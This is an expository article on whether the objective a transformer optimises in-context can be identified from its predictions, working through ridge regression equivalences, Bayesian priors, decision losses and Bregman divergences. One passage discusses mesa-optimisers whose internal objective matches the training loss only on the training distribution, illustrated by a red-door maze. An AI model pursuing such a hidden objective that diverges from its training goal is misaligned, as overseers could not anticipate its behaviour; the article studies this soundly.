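# Non-identifiability of the objective behind a learned in-context algorithm

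## In-context learners and what it means to identify their objective

An in-context learner is a trained network that predicts the label of a new input from labelled examples in its prompt, with its weights fixed. Most of the in-context learners that researchers study are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations will often translate the next one. Because the weights don't change, any learning must happen in the forward pass, the single run of computation from prompt to answer. Researchers have described that computation as minimising a loss, as updating a probability distribution and as running gradient descent. Several of these descriptions can give exactly the same predictions, in which case the predictions alone cannot determine which objective, if any, the network is optimising.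 Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited observations of a given kind would not determine it.

### The regression experiment

In-context learners are hard to study in natural language because nobody can write down the best possible answer to an arbitrary prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) used linear regression instead. For each prompt, they drew a weight vector w from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions, drew the inputs x₁, x₂, … from the same distribution, and computed the labels yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ without noise. The prompt lists these pairs and ends with an unlabelled input, whose label the network must predict. Since every prompt has a new w, the network has to estimate w from the pairs in that prompt. After 500,000 training steps of 64 prompts each, the network's error on new prompts was close to that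 of least squares and far below that of the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training.

The labelled examples are the context, D = (x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ). The predictor is the map from a context and a new input x′ to a prediction, ŷ = f(D, x′), whatever computation produces it. A network and a textbook formula can therefore have the same predictor. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) likewise treats a learning algorithm as a map from a data set to a function on inputs. One of its measures of agreement between two algorithms is the average squared difference between their predictions, which ignores how either algorithm computes them.

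In this experiment, a context with fewer than 20 examples does not determine w. Infinitely many weight vectors fit every pair exactly but give different predictions for most new inputs, so the predictor has to favour some over others. When researchers discuss priors, penalties and objectives, they are often trying to describe that preference.

### Three things called a loss

The training loss is the loss that set the network's weights during training. Garg and colleagues minimised

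L(θ) = E [ (1/(k+1)) Σᵢ ( f_θ(Dᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) − yᵢ₊₁ )² ],

where θ stands for all the weights of the network, Dᵢ for the first i examples of a prompt, the sum runs from i = 0 to k, and the expectation E averages over random prompts. The experimenters choose this function, and it plays no part in the computation once training has stopped. One could try to recover it from the finished network. In a comment on a LessWrong post by johnswentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, the user DragonGod proposed the name "artifact theorems" for results that infer, from a finished object, the objective of the process that made it. For the regression experiment that would be wasted effort, since the training loss stands in the published code.

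The inner objective is a different function, one that the forward pass minimises if the optimisation story is right. For regression the usual proposal is

J_D(v) = Σᵢ ( yᵢ − vᵀxᵢ )² + λ‖v‖².

Here v is a candidate for the task's unknown weight vector. The sum measures fit to the data, and the remaining term is a penalty that depends only on the candidate, with strength set by λ ≥ 0. The minimiser is the ridge regression solution. L is a function of millions of network weights and averages over all tasks, whereas J_D is a function of 20 numbers and concerns a single prompt. J_D does not appear in the training code. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence optimise such a function. Under this hypothesis, the network builds a temporary linear model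 of the sequence from the elements so far, improves it using the gradient of its squared error on those elements, and predicts with the improved model.

Bayesian descriptions of the predictor include a decision loss, which measures how bad a prediction is given the truth.

Suppose a task is a single slope w, equal to 0, 1 or 2. The prior, a probability distribution over possible tasks before any example is seen, assigns probability 1/2 to slope 0 and 1/4 to each of the others. Labels follow y = wx + noise, where the noise is 0 with probability 3/5 and +1 or −1 with probability 1/5 each. The context holds one example, x = 1 and y = 1. The likelihood of a slope is the probability of the observed label given that slope. It is 1/5 for slope 0, which needs noise of +1, 3/5 for slope 1, which needs none, and 1/5 for slope 2, which needs −1. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 1/10, 3/20 and 1/20.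 Dividing each by their sum, 3/10, gives the posterior, the updated distribution, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for slopes 0, 1 and 2.

The posterior mean is 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/6 = 5/6, which is not a possible slope. The MAP estimate, the single most probable value, is 1. The estimate a Bayesian should report depends on the loss function. For any estimate a, the expected squared error equals the posterior variance plus (a − 5/6)², so the posterior mean is the unique best estimate under squared error. Under zero–one loss, which is 1 for every wrong slope and 0 for the right one, the MAP estimate is best. Under absolute error, the posterior median is best, and here it is also 1.

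The same calculation links the decision loss to the training loss. A network minimises expected squared error over a population of tasks by outputting the posterior mean for each context, with the training distribution of tasks as the prior. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes in-context learning as amortised Bayesian inference. The network learns to do the inference once, during training, and the forward pass then approximates the map defined by Bayes' rule without explicitly applying the rule to a prior. This establishes which predictor minimises the training loss, but not how the network computes it, and so not whether the network has an inner objective at all.

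### The definition of identifiability

Let C be a set of candidates, and let O map each candidate to what an observer would see if that candidate were the true one. Candidates that O maps to the same observations form an equivalence class. The unknown is identifiable when every class has exactly one member, that is, when O is one-to-one. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) define the identifiability of an economic model this way in *identification*, an entry in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*. They add that a function of the unknown can be identifiable even when the unknown is not, provided that the function takes the same value for all candidates within each class.

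Textbooks define identification for the parameters of a statistical model. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, question whether the concept needs parameters, or even a statistical model, and the definition just given needs neither. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone. For in-context learners, it is enough to use the basic sense, in which the observer has unlimited data and the only obstacle is that different candidates yield the same data.

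The version closest to this problem comes from reward learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour or stated preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe each equivalence class by the changes to the reward that leave the observations unchanged, and say that the data determine the reward "up to" those changes. For instance, an objective might be identifiable up to an additive constant.

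The slope example can serve as a test case. Each candidate pairs a prior with a loss. The prior is either the skewed one above or a uniform one with 1/3 on each slope, and the loss is squared, absolute or zero–one, which gives six candidates. Each context holds one example with x = 1, whose label can be any whole number from −1 to 3. The observer sees the slope estimate for each label.

| Label in the context | Posterior on slopes 0, 1, 2 (skewed prior) | Mean, skewed prior | Mean, uniform prior | Median and MAP estimate, either prior |
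|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 6/7, 1/7, 0 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 7/4 | 7/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Four of the six candidates, those that combine either prior with absolute or zero–one loss, give the last column and so form one equivalence class. The two squared-loss candidates are each in a class of their own. Whether the decision loss is squared error is therefore identifiable in Dufour and Hsiao's sense, because the answer is constant within every class. The prior is not identifiable, because the large class contains both priors. An observer who already knew that the loss was squared error could tell which of the two priors was in use. Allowing more priors would enlarge the large class (2/5, 3/10, 3/10 would join it, for example).

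Which candidates fall into the same class also depends on what the observer sees. If every context had the label 2, the two squared-loss pairs would share a class, since both give 7/4. If the network output its whole posterior distribution instead of a single estimate, the observer could tell the priors apart but would learn nothing about the decision loss, which matters only when the distribution is reduced to one number. Unusual contexts can also help distinguish candidates. An example at x = 0 has a label that is pure noise, so the posterior equals the prior. The skewed prior with zero–one loss then gives an estimate of 0 and the uniform prior with absolute loss gives 1, although these two candidates agreed on every context in the table. A claim that an objective is or is not identifiable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the candidates and the observations.

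Skalse and colleagues prove that if one observation can be computed from another, it is at least as ambiguous as the other. Point predictions can be computed from a predictive distribution and a known decision loss, and a network's output can be computed from its activations, the numbers its layers pass along during the forward pass. In principle, then, observing the activations leaves no more ambiguity than observing the output. But an inner objective does not by itself determine any activations, since many procedures minimise the same function. Once activations are the observation, each candidate has to specify an algorithm and where in the network it runs, and there are far more such candidates than there are objectives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively through explanations of this kind for very small networks that compute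 Boolean functions, and found incompatible ones that passed the same internal tests perfectly.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a learned reward function need not be the true one if every member of its class leads to the same result in the intended use. Any member of the right class is enough to forecast a network's predictions on the contexts in the table, but the choice of member matters when forecasting its predictions at x = 0.

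### Predicting as if, and representing

"The network minimises J" can mean two things. On the weaker reading, the network's predictions match those of a system that minimises J. On the stronger reading, the network represents J or its gradient in its activations and uses it to make the prediction. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, summarise the optimisation hypothesis as the claim that the forward pass is "equivalent to optimizing an inner objective function in-context", and the word "equivalent" fits either reading.

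The weaker claim is very easy to satisfy if nothing restricts the candidate objectives. Take any predictor f and define J_D(a) = (a − f(D, x′))². The prediction f(D, x′) minimises this function for every context, so every predictor behaves as if it minimised something. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result about attributing goals and beliefs. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that treating a system as an agent is a stance an observer may take. In their framework, every system can be described as optimally pursuing some goal under some beliefs, though the description may be trivial, and in general there are many such descriptions. They count this as a strength of the approach, but it is more of a warning for someone who wants to know what a particular network is doing. An as-if claim is more informative when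 the candidates are few and simple, for instance when a single value of λ accounts for the predictions on thousands of contexts.

The stronger claim is about mechanism. One network could reproduce the skewed-prior mean in the table by storing its five entries. A second could multiply the prior by the likelihood, normalise and average. A third could start from a guess and step downhill on the expected squared error until it settled at 5/6. All three have the same predictor, but only the third uses the squared-error function to reach its answer. The second represents a prior but no loss, and the first represents neither.

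Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They define an optimiser by its internal structure, not its behaviour, so a bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in the bottle without running a search. They call the internally represented objective the "mesa-objective" and distinguish it from the "behavioral objective", the one that a perfect inference from behaviour would recover. Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" somewhat more loosely for their gradient-based mechanism, since a step of gradient descent needs the gradient of the objective but never its value. The mesa-objective matters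 because it may match the training loss only on the training distribution. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, and the two objectives lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

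## Ridge regression as the solution to several different problems

Six textbook descriptions of ridge regression, only some of which mention a penalty, give exactly the same prediction for every context and every new input. No new context can therefore distinguish between them the way blue doors distinguish between the possible objectives in the maze.

Write X for the matrix whose rows are the k inputs in the context and y for the column of their labels. The inner objective is then

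J_D(v) = ‖y − Xv‖² + λ‖v‖².

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives the minimiser from the gradient, which is 2(XᵀX + λI)v − 2Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Setting it to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

For λ > 0 the inverse exists, because vᵀ(XᵀX + λI)v = ‖Xv‖² + λ‖v‖² is positive for every nonzero v. For the same reason, J_D curves upwards in every direction, so w is its only minimizer.

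Take a context in one dimension with inputs 1 and 2, labels 1 and 3, and λ = 1. Then XᵀX = 1² + 2² = 5 and Xᵀy = 1×1 + 2×3 = 7, so w = 7/6. Expanding the objective confirms this:

(1 − v)² + (3 − 2v)² + v² = 6v² − 14v + 10 = 6(v − 7/6)² + 11/6.

Least squares without the penalty would give 7/5, so the penalty pulls the slope towards zero.

### A Gaussian prior

Now drop the penalty and suppose instead that each coordinate of the true weight vector comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each label carries Gaussian noise of variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

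‖y − Xv‖² / (2σ²) + ‖v‖² / (2τ²).

Multiplying by 2σ² turns this into J_D with λ = σ²/τ². The most probable v, the MAP estimate, is therefore the ridge solution. The expression is quadratic in v, so the posterior is Gaussian. A Gaussian peaks at its mean, so the ridge solution is also the posterior mean. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, points out that a smaller prior variance shrinks the estimate further towards zero, the prior mean. With σ² = τ² = 1, the posterior in the example is proportional to exp(−3(v − 7/6)²), a Gaussian with mean 7/6 and variance 1/6.

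With σ² = τ² = 4, the ratio λ is still 1, so the slope is still 7/6, and the two priors give the same predictions on every other context. A single prediction is enough to recover the ratio, since w = 7/(5 + λ) gives λ = 7/w − 5, but no number of point predictions will recover σ² and τ² separately. In Dufour and Hsiao's terms, the ratio is an identifiable function of the non-identifiable pair (σ², τ²).

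The two priors do differ in how uncertain they leave the prediction. The posterior covariance is σ²(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, a formula that Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, give in terms of the correlations between inputs. A new label at x′ adds its own noise, so its predictive variance is

σ² (1 + x′ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x′).

At x′ = 1, this variance is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6 for the pair (1, 1) and 4 + 4/6 = 14/3 for the pair (4, 4). (The first variance equals the slope only by coincidence.) Someone who knew the model was Gaussian and saw a variance of 14/3 could divide by 7/6 to get σ² = 4, and then obtain τ² from λ.

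A network that outputs a single number doesn't provide this variance, but the transformer in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) is trained to output both a mean and an uncertainty for each label. With a rich enough class of networks and unlimited training data, these converge to the Bayes-optimal mean and uncertainty.

Point predictions don't identify the training loss either. Given the context, the label at x′ has a Gaussian distribution centred on wᵀx′. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, its mean, which is optimal under squared error, equals its median, which is optimal under absolute error. Perfectly trained networks would therefore predict 7/6 at x′ = 1 under either loss. In the three-slope example, the two losses gave different predictions, 5/6 and 1, only because the posterior was asymmetric.

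Replacing squared error with absolute error in the inner objective changes the solution, although the same replacement in the outer objective does not. The function |1 − v| + |3 − 2v| + v² has its minimum at v = 1, whereas the squared-error version has its minimum at v = 7/6.

### Invented examples

Ridge regression is also equivalent to ordinary least squares, with no penalty, on a context with d invented examples added. There is one for each coordinate, with √λ in that coordinate, 0 in the others, and the label 0. Their squared errors sum to λ‖v‖², so ordinary least squares on the enlarged context minimises exactly J_D. In the running example, the invented input is 1 and its label is 0. This raises the sum of squared inputs from 5 to 6 and leaves the sum of input-label products at 7, so the least-squares slope is 7/6.

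*Encrypted accelerated least squares regression* (2017) credits this device to Allen in 1974, and *Elliptical Insights* (2013) credits a more general version to Marquardt in 1970. In Marquardt's version, the invented inputs only have to be uncorrelated and of the right total size. Four invented examples with input 1/2 and label 0 would give the same predictions here, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1. We therefore can't tell from the predictions how many invented examples there are, or whether there are any.

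Hastie describes another way to get the ridge solution, which uses many copies of each real example instead of zero labels. Each copy keeps its label but has independent noise of variance λ/k added to its input. With λ = 1 and k = 2 examples, the noise variance is 1/2, so the expected sum of the two squared inputs rises from 5 to 6. The expected sum of the input-label products stays at 7 because the noise has mean zero. Least squares on the noisy copies therefore approaches 7/6 as the number of copies grows.

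Whether a network "has a penalty" depends partly on how we write its inner objective. A penalty is supposed to be the part that doesn't depend on the data, but here the same function of v is written entirely as squared errors on data, some of it fictitious.

### Three ways to compute the same slope

Gradient descent reaches w by repeating the step

v ← v − η(XᵀXv − Xᵀy) − ηλv,

where η is the step size. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks the current estimate by a fixed fraction at every step. Each step multiplies the error v − w by the matrix I − η(XᵀX + λI), so the method converges from any starting point if η is positive and below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX + λI. In the example that bound is 1/3. Starting from 0 with η = 1/10, the estimates are 0.7, 0.98, 1.092 and so on, and the distance to 7/6 falls by a factor of 0.4 each time. Only the limit is ridge with λ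 = 1; stopping early gives a different predictor.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out one such step on one example with a constant number of layers and a hidden size proportional to d. They also prove that it can use the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix when one new example arrives, if the hidden size grows as d². Applied to the running example, the formula starts with the inverse 1/λ = 1, moves to 1/2 after the first example and to 1/6 after the second. The corresponding slopes are 0, 1/2 and 7/6. These inverses are also the posterior variances after zero, one and two examples when σ² = τ² = 1. Even someone who found the number 1/6 in the network's activations could read it either as a step in solving linear equations or as a measure of uncertainty. (Both constructions show what a transformer could compute. Training need not produce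 either.)

The kernel formula, also called the dual, never forms w at all. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so λw = Xᵀ(y − Xw), which means that w is a weighted sum of the inputs in the context. Writing w = Xᵀα and substituting gives

α = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, with the prediction Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢᵀx′.

The matrix XXᵀ holds the inner products between pairs of inputs. In the example, α = (−1/6, 2/3), and the prediction at x′ = 1 is 1 × (−1/6) + 2 × 2/3 = 7/6. The formula takes little computation when there are far fewer examples than dimensions, because the matrix to invert is k by k.

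The equivalence also extends beyond straight lines if we replace the inner product with another kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For any kernel, kernel ridge regression gives the same predictions as the posterior mean under a Gaussian process, a Gaussian prior over whole functions. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) covers this result, which has been well known since Kimeldorf and Wahba's work of 1970.

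### Rescaling, belief and procedure

Some of these objectives differ only by rescaling, so they are not rival hypotheses about what the network minimises. J_D and J_D/(2σ²) have the same minimiser, as does any positive multiple of J_D plus a constant. Sharma and colleagues average the squared errors over the examples instead of summing them, so their penalty strength is λ/k, or 1/2 in the running example. No experiment could favour a strength of 1 with summed errors over 1/2 with averaged errors, because the two objectives differ only by a factor of k.

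However, the rescaling has to be consistent across contexts. Suppose a network always averaged its errors and used a penalty strength of 1/2. With both examples in the context, this is equivalent to ridge with λ = 1 and gives a slope of 7/6. With only the first example, it is equivalent to λ = 1/2 and gives a slope of 2/3, whereas ridge with λ fixed at 1 gives 1/2. No single Gaussian prior with fixed noise would produce the averaged version, because the prior would have to become narrower as examples were added.

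Dropout can also match ridge regression on one context and differ on another. It sets inputs to zero at random with probability φ and scales up the rest so that the average is unchanged. By Hastie's formula for its effect on linear regression, φ = 1/6 gives exactly 7/6 with both examples, the same as ridge regression, but 5/6 with the first example alone, which differs from ridge regression. Agreement on one context is therefore weak evidence that two predictors are the same.

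The pairs (1, 1) and (4, 4) represent different beliefs about how noisy labels are and how widely slopes vary, and the difference can be tested. For a new label at x′ = 1, the chance of a miss by more than 3 units is about one in 180 under the first pair and about one in six under the second. Both pairs still give the same objective for point prediction. A penalty can also be chosen without any such belief. Hastie notes that someone who only wants to avoid numerical trouble when inverting XᵀX can pick a small value such as λ = 0.001.

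Among gradient descent, the Sherman–Morrison updates and the kernel formula, only gradient descent uses the gradient of J_D at each step, so only a network that ran it would satisfy the stronger reading of "minimises J". A network that ran the kernel formula would contain neither J_D nor a slope, although J_D would still describe its predictions perfectly.

### When the penalty tends to zero

As λ shrinks toward zero, the slope in the running example rises from 7/6 to the least-squares value of 7/5. Two examples are more than enough to determine this one number. The limit is more interesting when a context has fewer examples than dimensions, as the shorter contexts in Garg and colleagues' experiment do.

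The smallest case is one example in two dimensions, with input (1, 2) and label 5. Every vector on the line v₁ + 2v₂ = 5 fits it, including (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0), which predict 1, 3 and 5 for the new input (1, 0). The ridge solution is 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2), which tends to (1, 2) as λ approaches 0. This is the shortest vector on the line, with squared length 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

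As λ → 0, the ridge solution always converges to this minimum-norm solution. Any exact fit is the minimum-norm fit plus a component orthogonal to every input in the context. That component doesn't change the fitted labels and, by Pythagoras, can only increase the norm. Ridge solutions have no such component because they are weighted sums of the inputs. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) treats the minimum-norm fit as this limit.

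Setting λ to exactly 0 in J_D doesn't have the same effect. All three vectors then score zero, so the function no longer explains why the predictor chose (1, 2). The preference must come from something else, possibly the procedure used to minimize J_D. Hastie explains that gradient descent on squared error alone, started from zero, ends at the minimum-norm solution, because every gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs. If it started from (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the input, it would end at (3, 1). Without weight decay, the starting point determines which solution is chosen, as the prior mean did in the Bayesian description.

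In the Bayesian interpretation, λ → 0 can mean that the noise variance σ² tends to zero, as Akyürek and colleagues take it, or that the prior variance τ² tends to infinity. When the noise is exactly zero, σ²/τ² is 0 for any τ², so τ² cannot be inferred from point predictions. It could still be inferred from a reported variance, which for the input (1, 0) is 4τ²/5 because the single example provides little information about that direction.

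Real data often come close to this situation without reaching it. Sharma and colleagues fitted linear models to the critical temperatures of superconducting materials, using 81 features, many of them strongly correlated. Unpenalised least squares gave coefficients of opposite sign to the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass, which carry nearly the same information. They also report that, in general, the pattern of ridge weights can change drastically with the penalty strength while the accuracy of the predictions hardly changes. With inputs like these, an observer would probably need very precise predictions to work out λ, even when it can be done in principle.

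### Where the MAP estimate and the posterior mean separate

The MAP estimate and the posterior mean coincided above because the posterior was Gaussian. Replace the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|w|/b). It has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. The negative log posterior, multiplied by 2σ² as before, becomes

‖y − Xv‖² + (2σ²/b) Σⱼ |vⱼ|,

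with the constant that *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) also gives. Its minimiser is the lasso, a relative of ridge that sets some coefficients exactly to zero. The posterior mean now has to be computed separately, and *Testing Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2017) notes that statisticians can obtain it by drawing samples from the posterior.

Let σ² = b = 1, so that the penalty is 2|v|. With both examples in the context, the lasso slope is 6/5 and the posterior mean is about 1.201. Telling them apart in this context would require measuring predictions to a thousandth. With only the first example, x = 1 and y = 1, the lasso minimises (1 − v)² + 2|v|, which gives a slope of exactly 0. The posterior also peaks at 0, but about three quarters of its probability lies on positive slopes, and its mean is about 0.503.

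A network trained with squared error on tasks drawn from this Laplace prior would do best to predict with the posterior mean, 0.503, and not with the lasso, even though the lasso is the MAP estimate under that prior. According to *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013), a posterior mean under one prior can also be a MAP estimate under another, so this predictor also minimises squared error plus a penalty, though the penalty differs from the lasso's.

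## How losses and priors can be exchanged without changing predictions

Most of the equivalences for ridge regression rely on a Gaussian prior, but other priors allow exchanges too. Changing the loss can offset a change in the prior. If the noise is Gaussian, a suitable penalty can reproduce the posterior mean under any prior.

### Losses that share the posterior mean

Squared error is only one of infinitely many decision losses for which the posterior mean is the best estimate. To build another, take a differentiable function F that is strictly convex, so that its graph lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact. The Bregman divergence of F is the vertical gap, at w, between the graph and the tangent at a:

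D_F(w, a) = F(w) − F(a) − F′(a)(w − a).

When the Bregman divergence generated by F is used as a decision loss, its first argument is the truth w and its second is the estimate a. It is zero when a = w and positive otherwise. Choosing F(w) = w² gives the squared error (w − a)². For vectors, the gradient of F replaces F′ and an inner product replaces the multiplication.

Let μ be the posterior mean. If we average the loss over the posterior and subtract the average loss at μ, the terms in F(w) cancel:

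E[D_F(w, a)] − E[D_F(w, μ)] = F(μ) − F(a) − F′(a)(μ − a) = D_F(μ, a).

The right-hand side is positive unless a = μ, so the posterior mean is the unique best estimate. This holds for a posterior of any shape, as long as the averages are finite.

For example, F(w) = exp(w) gives an asymmetric loss. Guessing 1 when the slope is 0 gives a loss of 1, while guessing 0 when the slope is 1 gives a loss of only about 0.72. This asymmetry doesn't pull the best estimate below the posterior mean. If the posterior puts probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 on slopes 0, 1 and 2, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the guess a is exp(a)(a − 5/6), which is zero only at the posterior mean, 5/6. Squared error is also minimized there, so the table of slope estimates can't be used to tell the two losses apart.

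The best estimate depends on the order of the loss's arguments. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) proves that, with the estimate first and the truth second, the best estimate satisfies F′(a) = E[F′(w)]. For the exponential loss, this becomes exp(a) = E[exp(w)], which raises the estimate from 5/6 to about 1.07.

Conversely, if the mean minimises the expected loss for every random variable, then under mild conditions the loss is a Bregman divergence. Banerjee and co-authors proved this in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005). *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) credits the characterisation to Savage (1971) and Gneiting (2011).

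In one dimension, a short argument shows why. Take a smooth loss L(w, a) that is zero when a = w, and a distribution on two points, one below a and one above, whose mean is a. If a is the best estimate, the two probability-weighted slopes ∂L/∂a must cancel. The two probability-weighted distances w − a also cancel, because a is the mean. The ratio of slope to distance is therefore the same at both points. Since the points were arbitrary, the ratio depends only on a, and

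∂L/∂a = h(a)(a − w)

for some function h. A Bregman divergence has exactly this slope, with h equal to the second derivative of F.

The converse requires the mean to be optimal for every distribution, but an observer may see a narrower range of posteriors. If all the problems are Gaussian, for example, the class of losses also includes absolute error, which isn't a Bregman divergence.

A network that fails to output the posterior mean μ may reveal more about its training loss. By the identity above, outputting a instead of μ adds D_F(μ, a) to the expected loss, and this term depends on F. Suppose the network could output only whole numbers and the posterior mean were 0.55. Under squared error, the best output would be 1, since 0.45² is less than 0.55². Under the exponential loss, the best output would be 0, which adds about 0.18 to the expected loss, compared with 0.24 for 1. In principle,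 such errors could therefore help to identify the training loss, though one would need to know what limited the network.

### The product of prior and loss

After seeing a context D, a Bayesian chooses the estimate a that minimises

Σ_w π(w) p(D | w) L(w, a),

where π is the prior, p(D | w) the likelihood and L the decision loss. The prior and the loss enter only through their product. If we multiply π(w) by any positive function c(w), rescale it to sum to 1, and divide L(w, a) by c(w), the best estimate stays the same for every context.

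Suppose there are two hypotheses, w = 0 and w = 1, and the data don't favor either one. The prior is (0.5, 0.5), and the loss is squared error with weight 1 when w = 0 and weight 3 when w = 1. The expected loss of an estimate a is 0.5a² + 1.5(1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.75. A prior of (0.25, 0.75) with equal weights of 1 gives 0.25a² + 0.75(1 − a)², which is half the first expected loss for every a, so the best estimate is again 0.75.

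Informative data would not distinguish the two pairs. If the context is r times as probable under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 0, both pairs give the estimate 3r/(1 + 3r), which is 6/7 for r = 2. In the three-slope example, a uniform prior with a loss that doubles the squared error when the true slope is 0 always gives the same estimate as the skewed prior with ordinary squared error. Both give 3/4 even for the context at x = 0, which distinguished candidates that agreed everywhere else.

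Losses and priors can also be exchanged during training. Drawing one kind of task three times as often leads to the same ideal network as multiplying the errors on those tasks by three. Calling the training distribution the network's prior therefore assumes that the training loss gave every task equal weight.

Having the network output probabilities doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Suppose it outputs a probability q for hypothesis 1, and its loss is −log q when hypothesis 1 is true and −log(1 − q) when it is false. With the prior (0.5, 0.5) and weights (1, 3), the best output is q = 0.75, although the posterior probability is 0.5. An observer can read the output as a posterior only after ruling out such weights.

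In decision theory, this ambiguity appears as the question of whether an agent's beliefs and values can be separated. The statistician Herman Rubin concluded in 1987 that they can't. According to *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991), Rubin wanted a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour, but his axioms implied Bayesian behaviour even though he made them as weak as he could. The axioms concern which actions, or random mixtures of actions, an agent picks from each available set. When the agent knows the state of the world i, its choices determine a utility function Uᵢ (a loss with the sign reversed), but only up to a positive scale and an added constant. When it doesn't know the state, a further axiom implies that it maximises a weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ. Even if there is a genuine prior πᵢ, each weight is πᵢ multiplied by an arbitrary scale for Uᵢ, so the weights needn't form a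 probability distribution.

Wechsler reports that Rubin compared a single agent in several possible states of the world to a group of people. There is no general way to put different people's utilities on a common scale, and the agent's utilities in different states pose formally the same problem.

The standard theorem that derives a unique prior from preferences avoids this exchange between losses and priors by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes the assumption as "devoid of behavioral content", since the axioms don't imply it and infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

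The exchange requires the weights c(w) to be positive and finite, so it cannot turn a prior that excludes a task into one that allows it. The weights must also stay the same from one context to the next. If we know that the loss is (w − a)² for every w, with equal weights, then c(w) must be constant and the prior can no longer be traded against the loss.

### A penalty for every prior

Fixing the decision loss still leaves a choice between describing a predictor by its prior and describing it by a penalty. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, study an unknown w that an observer sees only through y = w + noise. In one dimension, this is a context with a single example at input 1. The noise is white and Gaussian, meaning that every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise of the same variance σ². Then, for any prior, there is a penalty φ such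 that the posterior mean minimises

½‖y − v‖² + φ(v)

for every y. Gribonval had already proved this case in 2011, and the joint paper extends it to other kinds of noise.

The proof in one dimension uses the derivative of the posterior mean f(y), which is the posterior variance divided by σ². Unless the prior puts all its mass on one point, this derivative is positive, so f is increasing and has an inverse g. If the penalty φ satisfies φ′(v) = g(v) − v, the derivative of the objective with respect to v is g(v) − y. This is negative when v is below f(y) and positive when v is above it, so f(y) is the minimizer. In higher dimensions, the derivative of f is the posterior covariance matrix divided by σ². Gribonval and Nikolova use the fact that this matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so f is the gradient of a convex function and a suitable penalty exists.

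Gribonval and Nikolova note that this penalty matches the negative log of the prior only when the prior is Gaussian, as in ridge regression.

Let w be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the noise have variance 1. The posterior odds in favour of +1 are exp(2y), so the posterior mean is

(exp(2y) − 1)/(exp(2y) + 1) = tanh(y).

The inverse of tanh is artanh, so φ′(v) = artanh(v) − v, and integrating from 0 gives

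φ(v) = v artanh(v) + ½ log(1 − v²) − v²/2

for v between −1 and 1. For y = 1, the posterior mean is tanh(1), about 0.76. At v = 0.76 the squared-error term has slope −0.24 and the penalty has slope 0.24, so the penalised problem has the same solution.

As a prior, this penalty would be badly wrong about w. The density exp(−φ(v)) is highest at v = 0, where the true prior has no mass, and falls by only about 18% towards ±1, where the true prior has all its mass. Predictions would change if we replaced the true prior with this density and still used the posterior mean, which would be about 0.27 for y = 1. To keep the predictions the same, we must use the posterior mean with the true prior and the MAP estimate with the substitute prior.

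The penalty can also change with the number of examples. Given k examples at input 1, the posterior mean is tanh(y₁ + … + yₖ), and the penalty that has to accompany ½Σᵢ(yᵢ − v)² is

v artanh(v) + ½ log(1 − v²) − kv²/2.

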